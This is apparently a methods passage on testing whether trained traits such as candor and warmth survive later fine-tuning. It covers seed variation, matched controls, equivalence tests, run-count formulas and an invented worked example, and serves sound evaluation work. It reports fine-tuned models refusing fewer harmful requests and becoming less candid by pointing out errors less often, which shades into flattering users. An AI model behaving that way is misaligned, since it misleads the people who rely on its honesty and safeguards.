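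Repeating the fine-tuning can change a model's scores, and retesting a single fine-tuned model can't reveal that variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases after training with three seeds, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. Averaging over the seeds gave more stable results.

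Activation readouts have the same problem. In Kaplan's experiments, a new seed changed some trait readings by about 20% of the full effect of harmful training, while resampling the test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%. Error bars based on the prompts alone would have been far too narrow.

A developer about to release a checkpoint can test that checkpoint alone. But to show that a dataset or training method preserves a model's character, researchers need several training runs, because the next run could turn out differently.

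### Matched control runs

Even harmless training can change a score. To find out how much of a change comes from the content of the training data, researchers run a matched control. They start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, settings and number of examples, but replace the responses with ones that lack the suspect content. Then:

effect of content = change after the training − change after the control

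In Costa and Vicente's four main models, for example, the consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code. Kaplan found similar side effects from training on correct medical advice, which reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off. This training also moved Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, although the model's behavior had not become more self-interested.

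Other controls have had almost no effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the average score for dangerous content rose by 0.175 after training on flawed data and fell by 0.016 in the controls. But one model, Ministral-3-14B, shifted by an average of 0.275 across behaviors after control training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. A developer therefore can't safely rely on a control result from another model.

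The control helps explain a loss, but the loss still counts against retention. If candor falls by 15 points after both kinds of training, the suspect content is probably not the cause, but the model is still less candid than it was at the reference checkpoint.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show retention

*Objective Matters* describes most of the dark triad shifts after shorter training as "not statistically distinguishable" from the original model. This means the study did not detect a change, which is weaker than showing that the traits stayed the same, because a small or noisy test can miss a large change.

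In one of Kaplan's comparisons, Llama declined unneeded resources 2.2 percentage points less often after training on correct medical advice than before. The change was not significant, but the 90% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 4.2, so the data were compatible with a loss of more than 8 points.

A very large test can lead a developer to reject a checkpoint over a trivial change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 trials, even an effect too small to matter will be statistically significant.

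An equivalence test asks whether the change is small enough. It has three steps:

1. Before seeing the results, the researchers set a margin, which is the smallest change that would matter.
2. They estimate the change from the reference checkpoint, with a 90% confidence interval.
3. They conclude that the trait survived, on that instrument, only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

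The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure is equivalent to running two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One test rules out a fall as large as the margin, and the other rules out an equally large rise. If only a loss matters, the researchers can check just the lower end of the interval.

In an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, the Llama comparison is inconclusive because its interval extends past −5. Kaplan's Qwen model, which was trained on mostly harmful advice, passes with reasoning on because its interval, −2.9 to +0.9, stays within the margin. But the same model showed drift with reasoning off, so passing an equivalence test supports a claim only about the settings tested.

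### Choosing the margin and the size of the test

The margin should reflect what would matter in practice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models that performed about equally well and set a margin of 5 percentage points, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. In a retention test, the margin can be set relative to the gain from character training. If training added 30 points of candor, a developer might decide that losing 6 would be too much.

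Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can always find one wide enough to pass. Zhang and Yang therefore describe margins calculated from the data as bounds on the effects that a study can exclude, not as proof of equivalence. They also warn that such bounds don't prevent small changes from accumulating. Five rounds of training that each lower the score by 4 points would all pass a 5-point margin if the developer compared each checkpoint only with the previous one. The total drop would be 20 points, so developers should compare every checkpoint with the reference checkpoint.

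Equivalence tests often need more training runs than researchers can easily afford. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for comparing two training methods, which would also suit a comparison with a matched control. For an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference, the number of runs of each kind is roughly:

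runs = 17 × (standard deviation between runs / margin)²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. In their example, which concerned image models, the standard deviation was 0.8 times the margin, and the test needed 12 runs of each kind after a correction for small samples. With the two runs the original study had used, the chance of passing was about 3%. They don't rely on the formula for fewer than five runs. More runs can't compensate for a narrow set of questions, because repeating the training shows only how the model does on the questions in the test.

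Another reason to compare results on individual questions is that two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared models with versions compressed to run more cheaply. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of these. Huang and Cai's item maps of sycophancy show a similar effect during post-training.

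These opposing changes also affect how many questions a test needs. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 math questions, although they disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that a test would need 2,730 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. That seems too few, because the calculation allows for failure at only one end of the margin. By Knopov and Shvai's reasoning, 2,730 questions would give about a 60% chance, and reaching 80% would take about 3,780.

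### Comparing changes across traits and instruments

An equivalence test applies to one instrument at a time. A method from psychology helps to show whether several instruments measure the same thing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and putting all the correlations between the scores in one table. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method. Otherwise, the scores may depend more on the method than on the trait.

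For retention, the table would hold correlations between changes from the reference checkpoint. With candor and warmth as the traits, it would contain three kinds of correlation:

| Changes compared | Example | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, different instruments | Candor questionnaire and candor probe | High |
| Different traits, one instrument | Candor questionnaire and warmth questionnaire | Lower |
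| Different traits, different instruments | Candor questionnaire and warmth probe | Lowest |

If self-rated candor and self-rated warmth rise and fall together, but neither matches changes in the model's behavior, the questionnaire is probably measuring something general, such as the model's tendency to claim good qualities.

A single training run gives only one change per instrument, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation. Researchers could fine-tune the reference checkpoint separately on 20 different datasets, for example, and correlate the changes across the resulting models. Successive checkpoints from one run are a poor substitute because each builds on the one before. The traits also need to be able to change separately. If harmful training makes a model both less honest and more dangerous, a high correlation between those two changes doesn't mean the instrument is faulty.

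No study described here has built the full matrix for fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues measured part of it for changes caused by prompts. Across the eight models, changes in questionnaire scores had correlations of only 0.003 to 0.105 with changes in the personas' choices in short scenarios about the same traits. The questionnaire changes were reproducible, keeping the same direction in 80% to 93% of event–trait combinations when the events were reworded. But each trait had only two scenarios, so noise in the choices may partly explain the weak correlations.

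### A worked example

In this invented example, a company trains a model to be candid and warm, then fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations full of soothing replies. It runs the fine-tuning with five random seeds. It also does five control runs on the same customer questions, with replies of similar length but no soothing language.

The company measures both traits with a questionnaire, a behavioral probe and an activation readout, and converts all the results to a scale from 0 to 100. The behavioral probe for candor records how often the model points out a serious error in a business plan. Before testing the later checkpoints, the company sets each margin at one-fifth of the gain from character training. It tests the reference checkpoint enough times to make the noise in its scores negligible.

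| Trait and instrument | Gain from character training | Noise floor | Margin | Later change (90% interval) | Change in control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candor, questionnaire | 40 | 2 | ±8 | −2 (−5 to +1) | −1 | Passes |
| Candor, probe | 30 | 3 | ±6 | −14 (−18 to −10) | −3 | Fails |
| Candor, readout | 20 | 1 | ±4 | −5 (−9 to −1) | −5 | Inconclusive |
| Warmth, questionnaire | 30 | 2 | ±6 | −1 (−4 to +2) | −1 | Passes |
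| Warmth, probe | 25 | 3 | ±5 | 0 (−4 to +4) | +1 | Passes |
| Warmth, readout | 20 | 1 | ±4 | −5 (−8 to −2) | −5 | Inconclusive |

The interval for the candor probe comes from the five training runs, in which the score changed by −9, −12, −14, −16 and −19. The mean change is −14 and the standard deviation is 3.8, so the standard error is 3.8 divided by the square root of 5, or 1.7. For five runs, a 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors, or 3.6 points, on either side of the mean, from about −18 to −10.

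The model still describes itself as candid, but it points out errors less often. The whole interval for the probe lies beyond the margin, so this is evidence of a loss, not just a failure to show retention. The average score kept just over half of its gain (R = 0.53).

A model can pass on one instrument and fail on another without the two conflicting, because their margins and precision differ. Here the company can compare the losses as shares of the original gain. The loss is at most 13% (5 of 40 points) according to the questionnaire's interval, but at least 33% (10 of 30) according to the probe's. These ranges don't overlap, so the conflict is unlikely to be noise.

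The candor readout fell by the same amount as the warmth readout, and both fell just as far in the control runs. The most likely explanation is that any fine-tuning shifts the readouts, so the candor readout shouldn't count as additional evidence of a loss of candor. But on the candor probe, the control lost only 3 points, so about 11 of the 14 points seem to come from the soothing replies.

The company can say that warmth survived, as measured by two instruments, and that the model still describes itself as candid, but not that its candor survived. The company doesn't yet know whether the model has become less candid in general or only about business plans.

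The most useful next step is a second behavioral probe of candor on a different subject, such as whether the model corrects a user's false belief about history. The company should run it on every saved checkpoint, including the one from before character training, and have people check some of the replies without knowing which checkpoint produced them. A similar fall in scores would suggest that the model has become less candid in general. If the model passes the new probe, the company should reread the business-plan replies for another explanation, such as replies that have become too short to mention the errors. Repeating the questionnaire would add little, because its interval is already well inside the margin.

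### What a retention claim should report

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh's proposed standard asks for the margin, an equivalence test, changes on individual questions, the required sample size and the outputs for every question. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, also asks researchers to publish the exact model version, test date, settings and prompts. For a claim that a trained trait survived, a short report would include:

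- the trait, the instrument, and the training between the reference and later checkpoints
- the scores before character training, at the reference checkpoint and at the later one, with the test settings, including whether the model reasoned before answering
- the noise floor, the effect of rewording the questions and the number of training runs
- the change in a matched control run
- the margin, the reason for it and when the researchers chose it
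- the 90% confidence interval for the change, and whether it lies wholly inside the margin
- the results for every instrument and trait tested, including those that failed or were inconclusive
- any sign that an instrument itself had changed, such as a failed check of measurement invariance, a new judge model or a refitted trait direction
- the model's responses and the score for each question
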